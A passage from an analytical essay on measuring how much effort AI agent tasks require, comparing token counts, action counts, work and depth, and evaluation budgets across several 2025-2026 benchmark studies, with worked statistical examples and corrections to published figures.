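All eight models solved the same 230 tasks and failed the same 100. They differed in token use even on the tasks they all solved, and their ranking by token use was about the same there as on the tasks they all failed. This suggests that the differences did not come mainly from some models taking on harder problems.

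On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. GPT-5 used less than 0.5 million more tokens on the tasks that all eight models failed than on the tasks that all eight solved. Replacing GPT-5 with either model therefore raised the average count by more than three times as much as moving GPT-5 from the solved tasks to the failed ones.

Bai and colleagues call token efficiency an inherent characteristic of the model, but their experiment can't quite establish that because they tried only one harness. Kimi-K2 might use fewer tokens with tools that suit it better. They did show that an agent's token count is hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens the same agent uses on other tasks, since two million tokens could be high for GPT-5 but low for Kimi-K2.

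### Checking the price of rereading

The researchers also broke down Claude Sonnet 4.5's tokens and cost by stage of the work, from setup to final checks. Cache reads made up the largest share of both at every stage. The researchers found this remarkable because an output token costs roughly 80 times as much as a cache read.

For Sonnet 4.5, the correct ratio of the output price to the cache-read price is 50. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $15 per million output tokens and $0.30 per million tokens read from the cache, the same prices Anthropic charged in October 2025. The figure of 80 matches the GPT-5 prices in the paper's appendix, which are $10 and $0.125.

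This mistake doesn't undermine the finding, because the true prices make it easier for cache reads to dominate. At the true ratio of 50, cache reads cost more than output once the model rereads more than 50 tokens for each token it writes, rather than more than 80. The appendix's formula for GPT-5 also charges cached input at 20% of the normal input price, though the prices listed next to it put it at 10%. If the researchers used the formula as printed, their GPT-5 costs are somewhat too high, but the token counts are unaffected.

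### The fewest tokens any agent needed

Tokens look like a much better measure of difficulty in AISI's analysis, which asked a different question. For each task, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent used in a successful run with how long the task takes a skilled person. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks, attempted by 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and 78 of AISI's own hacking exercises, attempted by 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

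The two quantities follow a power law. If $t$ is the human time and $T_{\min}$ the fewest tokens,

$$T_{\min} \approx c\,t^{\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\beta$ is between about 0.7 and 1.0. On the natural reading of this formula, a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens.

The pattern holds even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so AISI argues that the minimum must depend on the work the task requires, and not just on wasteful habits. That is plausible, but the lowest token count recorded for a success is only an upper bound on what the task requires, and this bound is closer to the true minimum for some tasks than for others.

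Suppose successful runs on a task use 1, 2 or 4 million tokens with equal probability. If agents have solved it ten times, the lowest token count among those successes is almost certainly 1 million. If they have solved it only once, the expected count is 2.3 million. Long tasks have fewer successes, so their lowest counts tend to be too high, which makes the curve of tokens against task length too steep. Token limits have the opposite effect. They cut off the attempts at long tasks that use the most tokens, so the remaining successes are those that used fewer, and the curve comes out too flat.

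The floor also moves over time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by AISI researchers, compared generations of models on six benchmarks. On four of them, newer models needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. Adding 2026 models would therefore probably lower a minimum taken over models from 2023 to 2025. AISI expects that the floor may move, and notes that individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

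### Thousands for a minute, millions for an hour?

AISI says in a footnote that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. These round numbers don't fit the exponent given alongside them.

An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 0.7 should multiply the tokens by $60^{0.7}$, or about 18, and an exponent of 1.0 should multiply them by 60. Going from thousands of tokens to millions is a thousandfold increase, which would need an exponent of about 1.7. Even if we read "thousands to millions" generously, as 9,000 to 1 million, the exponent would have to be 1.15.

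One possible explanation is that the fit runs the other way. AISI doesn't state which variable it regressed on which. It plots tokens against human time, which suggests that it predicted tokens from time. If it predicted time from tokens instead, with an exponent of 0.7, then turning the equation around gives tokens an exponent of $1/0.7$, or 1.43. Here is what each version implies if an hour's task takes 2 million tokens:

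| Exponent for tokens | One minute | One hour | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 114,000 | 2 million | 26 million |
| 1.0 | 33,000 | 2 million | 80 million |
| 1.43 (equation turned around) | 5,800 | 2 million | 390 million |
| AISI's round numbers | thousands | millions | billions |

The third row comes closest, but when the points are scattered, one can't reverse a regression by taking the reciprocal of its slope. The slope for predicting tokens from time times the slope for predicting time from tokens equals $r^2$, the share of variance that the line explains. If $r^2$ is 0.6 and one slope is 0.7, the other is 0.86, not 1/0.7, or 1.43. So the third row would overstate how fast tokens rise with time, even if the guess about the direction is right.

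AISI's own examples offer another check on these estimates. The Last Ones, its test that simulates an attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If tokens are proportional to time, that is 1.5 million per hour and 25,000 per minute. With an exponent of 0.7, it is 3.7 million for an hour's task and about 210,000 for a minute's. The estimate of millions for an hour seems right, but thousands for a minute is too low. The estimate of billions may come from a test in which a model had to rebuild existing software from scratch. The model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks, but that is how much one model spent, which may be more than the task required.

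AISI lists a paper with the details as forthcoming, but it doesn't seem to be out yet. It should show which way the regression ran.

### Why both results can be right

The weak correlation and the power law are compatible, mainly because the two studies cover very different ranges of task length. The experts expected all but three tasks in SWE-bench Verified to take four hours or less, and they sorted the tasks into broad groups, so a 20-minute task and a 55-minute task get the same rating. The tasks in the AISI analysis range from minutes or less to many hours, and METR timed people on many of its own tasks instead of asking for estimates.

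A narrow range weakens any correlation. Suppose tokens follow a power law with some scatter:

$$\log T = a + \beta \log t + \varepsilon .$$

Let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation of $\log t$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ that of the scatter. The correlation between $\log T$ and $\log t$ is then

$$r = \frac{\beta\sigma_t}{\sqrt{\beta^2\sigma_t^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}},$$

and if both logarithms follow bell curves, Kendall's tau is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$. Take an exponent of 0.85 and assume that tasks of equal length typically differ from the trend by a factor of 3 in tokens. The only thing that changes between the rows below is how much the tasks differ in length.

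| Typical spread in human time | Correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The close match between 0.31 and the measured 0.32 is no evidence that the inputs are right, because they are invented. But the example shows that the same law can look weak across fairly similar tasks and strong across tasks that range from minutes to days. The weak result is the relevant one for someone who wants to tell a half-hour bug from a two-hour bug.

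The studies also summarise the runs differently. Bai and colleagues use averages, and one long detour can raise an average a lot without changing the minimum. Suppose four runs on task A use 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 4 million tokens, and four runs on task B use 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 million. Task A looks almost twice as big as task B if we compare averages (1.5 million against 0.8 million), but smaller if we compare minimums (0.5 million against 0.7 million).

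Finally, the averages include failed runs, while the minima come only from successful ones. The 100 tasks that all eight models failed have no successful runs to take a minimum from, so AISI's method would drop those tasks, which make up a fifth of the benchmark.

Of these differences, the range of task lengths probably matters most, because it could produce a tau near 0.3 on its own. Bai and colleagues have released all their runs, so this would be fairly easy to test by recalculating tau with only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. If tau stayed near 0.3, averaging and failed runs would not be the cause.

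### What tokens in a failed run measure

Failed runs deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Suppose that in a particular run, the agent would reach a solution after $R$ tokens, would stop by itself after $G$ and has a budget of $B$. The log then shows

$$T = \min(R, G, B).$$

If the agent succeeds, the log shows $R$, an amount that was enough to complete the task. If it fails, the log shows either $G$, which depends on how long the agent keeps trying, or $B$, which depends on whoever set up the test. A failed run shows only that $R$ was larger than the amount spent, and $R$ may be infinite for an agent going in circles.

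An agent that repeats the same steps until its token budget runs out will use 2 million tokens with a budget of 2 million, and 20 million with a budget of 20 million. Another agent might submit a wrong answer to the same task after 300,000 tokens under either budget. The largest of these counts is about 67 times the smallest, although the task is equally hard in every case.

Similarly, on the 100 tasks that every model failed, Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens than on the tasks that every model solved. That increase was at least four times as large as the one for GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise when they are unable to solve a task, so they keep exploring and retrying. The failed tasks may also require more work, but that can't explain why the increase was so much larger for Kimi-K2, because all the models faced the same tasks.

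Newer models also produce long runs that achieve little. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of 12 tasks on running computer infrastructure, describes one attempt that took 1,630 steps and about 60 million input tokens. That is about 37,000 input tokens per step, which isn't an unusually long context, so the total was large because the agent took so many steps. Over the whole benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash read about 228 million tokens at an estimated cost of $194, yet it scored below the leading Claude models. Claude Fable 5 passed 91.7% of its attempts for $58, and Grok 4.5 passed 86.1% for $15.

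On open-ended tasks, the number of tokens spent can mostly reflect the budget, even when the run succeeds. *Infrathon* (2026) had agents speed up the software that AI systems run on, where they can always look for another improvement. Agents typically reached 90% of their final score after 11.5% of the time budget on modules, the pieces of work that needed the least time, and after 40.8% on whole systems. An agent that keeps working until time runs out therefore spends most of its tokens on the last 10% of its score, and with twice the time it would presumably spend about twice as many. The study found that more interaction didn't guarantee a better result, although its token counts leave out hidden reasoning.

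For these reasons, researchers measuring how much effort a task takes usually count only successful runs. METR (2026), in a note on ways to measure ability, considers the least an agent must spend to reach a given score, noting that this is finite only if the agent can reach that score. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) likewise calculates wasted effort only for successful runs, on the grounds that a failed run isn't efficient just because it used little effort.

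McFadyen and colleagues stop counting at the agent's first correct answer, because anything it does afterwards would inflate the count. In some of their tests, the agent doesn't find out whether an answer is right and continues until its budget runs out or it starts repeating itself.

Using only successes can distort comparisons between models. A stronger model solves harder tasks, which probably take more tokens, so its average over successes can be higher even if it is more efficient on every task. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on the tasks that all the models could solve. The main pattern stayed the same, so this problem didn't explain their result. However, we can learn little about work at the frontier from tasks that the weakest model can solve.

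Failed runs still cost money, so the relevant quantity for someone paying the bill is the expected number of tokens per success. If attempts are independent, this is the average number of tokens per attempt divided by the success rate. An agent that uses 1 million tokens per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time needs 4 million tokens per success on average.

### When more tokens go with better answers

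People often cite an analysis in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) as evidence that using more tokens improves performance. The article describes a product in which a lead agent divides a research question among subagents that search in parallel. In results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, three factors explained 95% of the variance in performance. Token use alone explained 80%, and the other two factors were the number of tool calls and the choice of model.

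Anthropic doesn't state what the variance is taken across, so the 80% figure may not contradict the finding that runs that used more tokens on the same coding task were hardly more successful. If each data point is one agent setup, with its score averaged over many questions, the figure shows that setups that use more tokens tend to score higher. It would not show whether hard questions take more tokens than easy ones.

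Averaging can also make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose differences in token use between setups account for 5% of the variance in individual attempts, and the other 95% is independent noise. Averaging 100 attempts per setup cuts the noise variance from 0.95 to 0.0095, so token use then explains $0.05/(0.05+0.0095)$, or 84%, of the variance in the averages. A developer could rely on that figure to choose between setups, but it would be almost useless for judging a single run.

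Tool calls may also matter more than the remaining 15 percentage points suggest, because each call adds tokens. When two factors rise together like this, the analysis attributes everything they both explain to the one entered first.

Anthropic has other evidence that using more tokens helped on this kind of work. Its multi-agent system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal test, and such systems typically used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. This should work well for searching, since several agents can look in different places at once. But the model also mattered, since moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

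Token ratios transfer poorly from one study to another. Anthropic found that agents use about four times as many tokens as chats, while Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Agents that fix software reread a great deal, but a gap this large suggests that the two studies also counted different things.

The research system's token use also depends on rules about effort in its prompts. The developers added these rules because early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Simple fact-finding gets one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than ten subagents. Harder questions will therefore use more tokens partly because the agents are following the rules. If the lead agent mistakes an easy question for a hard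 one, the token count will be high even though the question was easy.

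## Can the effort a task requires be separated from an agent's habits?

The effort a task requires can be only partly separated from an agent's habits. Required effort is the least that any way of doing the task would take, while a log records only one way. One can work out this minimum from the task itself, or push agents to use as little effort as possible and record how low they get. Both approaches remove much of what is specific to one agent, but the result still depends on what the agent already knows.

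### The fewest actions a perfect agent would need

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues introduce HORIZON, a benchmark built around the simplest definition. A task's intrinsic horizon, $H^*$, is the smallest number of effective actions an optimal agent needs to finish it. In their example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars takes eight actions, from the first search to the checkout. $H^*$ stays at eight even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps clicking a dead button.

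They also measure how complicated the plan is by its compositional depth, $s$, which is the largest number of decision points on any path through the task. A plain sequence of steps has an $s$ of 1. An instruction to do B if A holds and C otherwise, and then merge the results, has an $s$ of 3. They announce three measures but define only these two.

Even a perfect agent has to use the tools it is given, so $H^*$ depends on them. The travel-budget task took between 1 and 85 calls depending on the tools, and that difference would remain if the agent were perfect.

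It's also unclear what the perfect agent knows at the start. If it knows everything, it can write down the names of the people who overspent without opening any records. The minimum effort for an all-knowing agent therefore leaves out the effort of finding things out, which is most of the effort in debugging or research. The headphone example avoids this problem only because the shopper doesn't know at the start which headphones to buy.

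Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest establishing $H^*$ from an expert's demonstration, a program that solves the task, or a formal specification. A demonstration gives only an upper bound, since the expert may have missed a shortcut.

### Lengthening tasks one piece at a time

HORIZON's experiments avoid some of these difficulties by starting with short tasks and making them longer, so that $H^*$ has to rise even if nobody knows its exact value. One method inserts steps that no agent can skip, such as making a log file read-only and checking that this worked before making it writable. The other joins $k$ independent tasks into one. If their separate minimums are $H_1^*, \dots, H_k^*$, the combined task needs

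$$H^* = \sum_{i=1}^{k} H_i^* + \varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ is the extra effort of switching between tasks and checking that one hasn't disturbed another.

The project page for HORIZON lists up to eight levels for operating-system and database tasks, which were lengthened by inserting steps. It lists up to four levels for web tasks and five for robot tasks, which were lengthened by joining tasks together. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. In all four areas, success held steady or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks.

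The steepest decline was on the robot tasks, in which two simulated arms move coloured cubes:

| Success rate | Shortest tasks | Longer | Longer still | Longest reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

If GPT-5-mini had done five subtasks independently with a success rate of 92.6% on each, it would have completed all five 68% of the time, far more often than it did. The subtasks must have interfered with each other. In one failed run, the agent tried to pick up a second cube while the gripper was still holding the first.

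The numbers are small, consistent with nine tasks run three times each. For the web and operating-system tasks, Wang, Bai and colleagues also started with only those that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which makes the later drop look larger.

The robot agent wrote its whole plan in a single reply before anything moved, so a longer task meant a longer plan but never a second round. The steepest decline in the study happened with no increase in rounds, so the number of actions and the number of rounds can't be measures of the same length.

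### Work and depth

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work from depth, two terms borrowed from parallel computing, in tasks where an agent types commands into a terminal. Work is the number of operations the task needs if one knows the state of the computer in advance. Depth is the number of rounds that must happen one after another because the agent can't choose its next commands until it has read the last output.

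Ten independent edits have a work of about 10 and a depth of 1, since one script can make them all. Ten repairs can have the same work but a depth of 10 if each one reveals a new error message that the agent must read before it knows what to repair next.

Depth comes from output that the model couldn't plan for, like an unfamiliar error or a piece of code it has to patch. A chain of dependent steps doesn't always create depth. If each of ten files contains the name of the next file to open, a script can open them in order on its own.

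In symbols, let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all command sequences that complete the task from its actual starting state, and let $|a|$ be the number of lines in sequence $a$. Then

$$W^* = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} |a| .$$

For depth, let $\pi$ be a strategy for choosing commands and $n_\pi(e)$ the number of rounds it needs when the computer starts in state $e$. Let $\mathcal{E}$ contain every solvable starting state that differs from the real one only in details the instruction leaves open, such as software versions and file contents. Then

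$$D^* = \min_{\pi} \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} n_\pi(e) .$$

Taking the maximum rules out the all-knowing agent, because a strategy must work in every possible state and can't score better by guessing the real one. Suppose a settings file could be in either of two folders. A script that looks in both and edits whichever file it finds always finishes in one round, so the depth is 1. If the file could contain any of thousands of mistakes, no script of reasonable length can list all the repairs, so the agent has to read the file first and the depth is at least 2.

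### Estimating depth with a cap

Nobody can search through all strategies, so Huang and colleagues estimate depth by forcing agents to hurry:

1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempts the task twice with up to 150 rounds. If it fails both times, the task gets no estimate.
2. The same model tries again with a cap of one round, then 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, with up to two attempts at each. The instructions state the cap, and the harness stops the run when the agent reaches it.
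3. The smallest cap at which the model passes is its estimate. Caps at or above the number of rounds in an earlier success count as passed.
4. A second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, tries the caps below that estimate. The lower of the two results is the task's measured depth, $D$.

Telling the agent about the cap is essential, because otherwise it would work at its usual pace until the harness cut it off, and the result would again measure its habits. The notice also advises the agent to batch commands and skip unnecessary steps.

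Not every model can follow this advice. Huang and colleagues tested models on ten independent steps and on a ten-step chain that a script could follow, with a cap of three rounds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash passed all 12 of their runs. The older DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed none, because it kept doing one or two steps at a time. As a control, the researchers encrypted each step with the answer to the previous one, so every step needed its own round. No model completed six such steps in three rounds.

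They estimate work by counting the lines of the task's reference solution, leaving out blank lines and comments. This method is simpler, but the count depends on how concisely somebody wrote the solution.

### Most of the audited tasks are shallow

Huang and colleagues applied the method to 734 tasks from six datasets. AI systems generated the tasks in four of the datasets. People wrote the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and reviewed those in TerminalWorld, which come from recordings of real terminal sessions. The medians below cover solved tasks only, and the round counts come from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's shortest successful run without a tight cap.

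| Dataset | Solved / sampled | Depth of 3 or less | Median depth | Median rounds | Median lines of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 94 / 100 | 100% | 1 | 5 | 58 |
| FACET | 53 / 210 | 92% | 2 | 7 | 204 |
| SETA | 91 / 100 | 98% | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| RST | 58 / 200 | 79% | 2 | 7 | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37 / 39 | 89% | 1 | 8 | 44 |
| TerminalWorld | 68 / 85 | 90% | 1 | 9 | 11 |

Of the 296 solved synthetic tasks, 94% needed no more than three rounds. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten had a depth of 1, meaning an agent could pass them with its first batch of commands, before reading any output. The tasks from people were hardly deeper.

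By default, agents took several times more rounds than the tasks required. On 88 TMax tasks with a median depth of 1, Gemini 3 Flash took a median of eight rounds. Across all six datasets, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took six to ten rounds on 170 tasks, 96 of which had a depth of 1.

The researchers then checked whether depth predicts how often other models pass. Across the 105 solved tasks from the two human-curated datasets, deeper tasks tended to have lower pass rates after controlling for work (the rank correlation was −0.31, or −0.49 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone). Once depth was accounted for, the number of rounds an agent took without a cap added nothing detectable to the prediction (+0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to +0.26). The rounds beyond a task's depth seem to be mostly habit, which may also be why the longest tasks on Toolathlon were not clearly harder than those in the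 middle.

A correlation of −0.31 is still weak, explaining only about a tenth of the remaining variation in rank, while −0.49 explains about a quarter. Terminal-Bench's own difficulty ratings, which take less work to produce, did almost as well, with a correlation of −0.46 with pass rates, though on a somewhat different selection of tasks. The labels that generators attached to synthetic tasks were nearly useless, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11.

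Depth didn't make tasks harder by itself, either. Only tasks with both high work and high depth had clearly lower pass rates. A likely reason is that neither work nor depth measures the number of decisions. A script can have a hundred nearly identical lines, and an agent can spend ten rounds waiting for a program to finish. As in Vending-Bench, the number of decisions probably matters most, and a task may require many decisions only when both work and depth are high.

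### Where depth comes from

Because existing tasks were so shallow, Huang and colleagues had an agent generate 105 deeper ones, most of them with six segments. The generating agent carried out each segment on real software before writing the instructions for it. Every segment had to include a step where the usual approach fails in a way that an agent can discover only by trying it. One task is to make a network plugin work with a newer version of the program that loads it. Copying the plugin to the new version's folder appears to succeed, but the program looks for it somewhere else.

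DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of these tasks, and 44 of them had a measured depth of at least 40. The segments arrive one at a time, which forces at least six rounds but can't explain a depth of 40. Huang and colleagues also merged the segments of 25 tasks into single instructions. Depth didn't fall for 17 of them, but the model failed to solve nine of those 17 within the original cap.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

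The method gives no depth for 333 of the 734 tasks, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never solved them. An agent-free measure would be most useful for these tasks. The sample also leaned towards solvable tasks. Where datasets came with earlier results, Huang and colleagues chose only tasks that some model had passed in those results, or closely related tasks.

Adding the second model lowered the estimate on 40 of the 160 existing tasks where it ran, usually by one cap. A third model might lower it on more tasks. The estimate can also be too low, because $D^*$ refers to the worst starting state and the agents faced only the real one. An agent that guesses the right folder passes in one round even if a careful agent would need two.

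The harness also affects how many rounds a task takes. It waits at most 60 seconds for a command before the next round, so a ten-minute installation takes about ten rounds. It also cuts long output to 10,000 bytes, and the agent may need more rounds to read the rest. Huang and colleagues deliberately count these rounds as depth. A harness that waited longer would reduce the measured depth of some of these tasks without changing the tasks themselves.

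The caps are coarse, particularly at the top. A task that needs 21 rounds gets a depth of 40. The plugin task has a depth of 40 even though a model had already finished it in 37 rounds.

Two attempts per cap also leave a lot to chance. If an agent passes 30% of the time with a sufficient cap, it will fail both attempts 49% of the time, and the task will look deeper than it is. This error is most common on hard tasks, so it could create a false link between depth and difficulty. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had passed in both of its runs without a tight cap. The correlation on the human-curated tasks strengthened to −0.43, so chance failures don't explain the result.

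Even a perfect estimate of depth would not give the least effort in every unit. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved a task in one round, it wrote 1.98 times as many tokens as it did without a cap, because it reasoned about what might be on the computer instead of looking. If the same ratio held for an eight-round version of the invented bug fix, solving it in one round would cut the input from 96,000 tokens to 5,000 but raise the output from 4,000 to about 8,000. The run with the fewest rounds is not the run with the fewest output tokens, so "required effort" has a definite value only for a specified unit.

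### How length turns into difficulty

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and can't repair a mistake. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. The length at which its success rate falls to $q$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln q}{\ln p} .$$

| Success per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
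| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. An improvement in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long.

The six-segment tasks show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, this 14-point difference becomes a threefold gap. Claude completed about 47% of runs and GLM 16%.

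Huang and colleagues calculated 0.88 and 0.74 as geometric means of the pass rates on the six segments, so their sixth powers (46% and 16%) have to match the overall results apart from rounding. The match therefore doesn't confirm that the segments are independent. The harness also ends a run at the first failed segment, so the agent can't repair the failure later.

### Errors are neither constant nor independent

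In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with human minutes in place of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need, its 50% time horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task would have a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long.

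A constant failure rate also implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was a quarter to a sixth as long. The success rate therefore declines more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

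Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success against task length can't establish this, because the same curve can arise if some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose the agent succeeds at 98% of steps in half of the tasks and at 99.9% in the other half. On average it completes 66% of 50-step tasks and 52% of 100-step tasks. If the failure rate were constant and the same for every task, it would complete only 43% of the 100-step tasks, so the second 50 steps look safer than the first. But the failure rate never changes within any task. Most of the risky tasks have failed by step 50, so the tasks still running are mostly safe ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in his original essay.

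Experiments that check every step give a more direct answer, and in two of them errors became more frequent as the run went on.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every round, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or know anything, so any failure was a failure of execution. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 rounds. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, the share of error-free runs would not have fallen below half until round 69.

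To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written themselves. Even with a correct history, at least the smaller models were less accurate in round 100 than at the start. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did on the next addition, even though earlier mistakes did not count against its score. Very large models handled a correct history almost perfectly but still did worse after errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

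Reasoning also helped when models had to add many numbers in a single reply. The longest sum that GPT-5 got right at least 80% of the time had 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude one in 1,900. An ordinary test of single steps would not detect that difference. These 2025 models worked without tools, and an agent with a command line could do the whole sum with a short script. The result therefore measures how accurately the models carry out steps, not which tasks agents can complete.

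Zhao tested whether the same steps become harder when they are part of a longer task. Qwen3-8B had to start from a number and repeatedly multiply by one listed value and add another. When the task ended after 24 steps, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. If the second half had been as reliable as the first, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would have been about 50 percentage points higher.

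A follow-up found that most of the drop on the first 24 steps came from the longer lists of values in the prompt, and very little from the request for more steps. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop. A model's success rate per step therefore isn't fixed, and a rate measured on short tasks can't be assumed to hold on long ones.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are permanent, but agents can often notice and fix their errors, and the formula would be too pessimistic for an agent that does this well. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. That figure is probably lowered by the long stretches in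 which agents carry on after going wrong, such as one agent's 81 turns waiting for a reply. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

### Difficulty as the cost of finding a solution

Work and depth don't measure how hard a solution is to find. The puzzle whose three-line solution almost no agent finds has a work of 3 and possibly a depth of 1. An older theory, presented in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable solution and verify that it works.

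The definition builds on a method by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which tries all possible programs and gives shorter ones more time. If a solution is $L$ bits long and takes $S$ steps to run, the search finds it after roughly $2^L \times S$ steps. On a logarithmic scale, the difficulty is then about

$$\min_{\pi}\,\big[L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi)\big],$$

where the minimum is over all acceptable solutions $\pi$. Each extra bit doubles the search. If the outcome depends partly on chance, Hernández-Orallo adds the cost of the repeated trials needed to verify a solution.

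He also points out that one can't sensibly apply this to a single problem, such as sorting one particular list, because a program could just print the memorised answer. Difficulty has to refer to a whole family of problems. The all-knowing agent raises the same problem, and Huang and colleagues deal with it in much the same way, by using a set of possible starting states.

Calculating the exact value would mean ruling out every program with a lower value. Even 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ programs, too many to check one by one. Any known solution gives only an upper bound.

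A blind search also starts with no knowledge, so it would take unimaginably long to find a routine 300-line installation script that a model trained on thousands of similar scripts can write immediately. One could count $L$ in a language with built-in commands for common jobs, but somebody has to decide which jobs are common, and that depends on what the agent has learned. Usable measures therefore rely on the results of actual agents. They are either an upper bound, such as the fewest tokens any agent needed, or a difficulty score estimated from which agents pass which tasks.

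## How does the choice of budget change what an evaluation finds?

Whether an agent passes a task depends partly on when the evaluator stops it. Every evaluation needs a limit, whether in rounds, tokens, time or money. If the limit is too tight, an agent that would have succeeded later counts as unable to do the task.

### Each kind of limit stops different agents

Two hypothetical agents can both fix the same bug, starting from the same 5,000-token prompt. The first takes 100 steps. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to its history, 300 of which the agent writes. The second takes 30 steps. Each adds 4,000 tokens, 3,000 of which the agent writes, mostly as reasoning. Both agents write 100 tokens per second.

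| | Small steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 100 | 30 |
| Tokens processed | 5.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Writing time | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cost at Opus 5 prices, with caching | $4.07 | $3.89 |

A limit of 50 rounds stops the first agent halfway and doesn't affect the second. A limit of 3 million tokens also stops only the first agent, after about 72 rounds. But a limit of ten minutes stops only the second, with a third of its work still to do, even if the tools take no time. A limit of $5 lets both finish. With any of the first three limits, the evaluator would conclude that only one of the agents can fix the bug.

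### Success over a range of budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much the limit matters by giving models far more tokens than usual and recording when each success came. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added AISI's earlier results from two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. The limits ranged from 5 to 100 million tokens per run.

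For run $i$, let $s_i$ be the best score it reaches and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score. With a budget of $t$ tokens, the run would have scored

$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \kappa_i \le t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the success curve is the average of $S_i(t)$ over all runs. Suppose three of four runs succeed, after 1, 3 and 8 million tokens. The curve is at 25% for a budget of 2 million, 50% for 5 million and 75% for 10 million.

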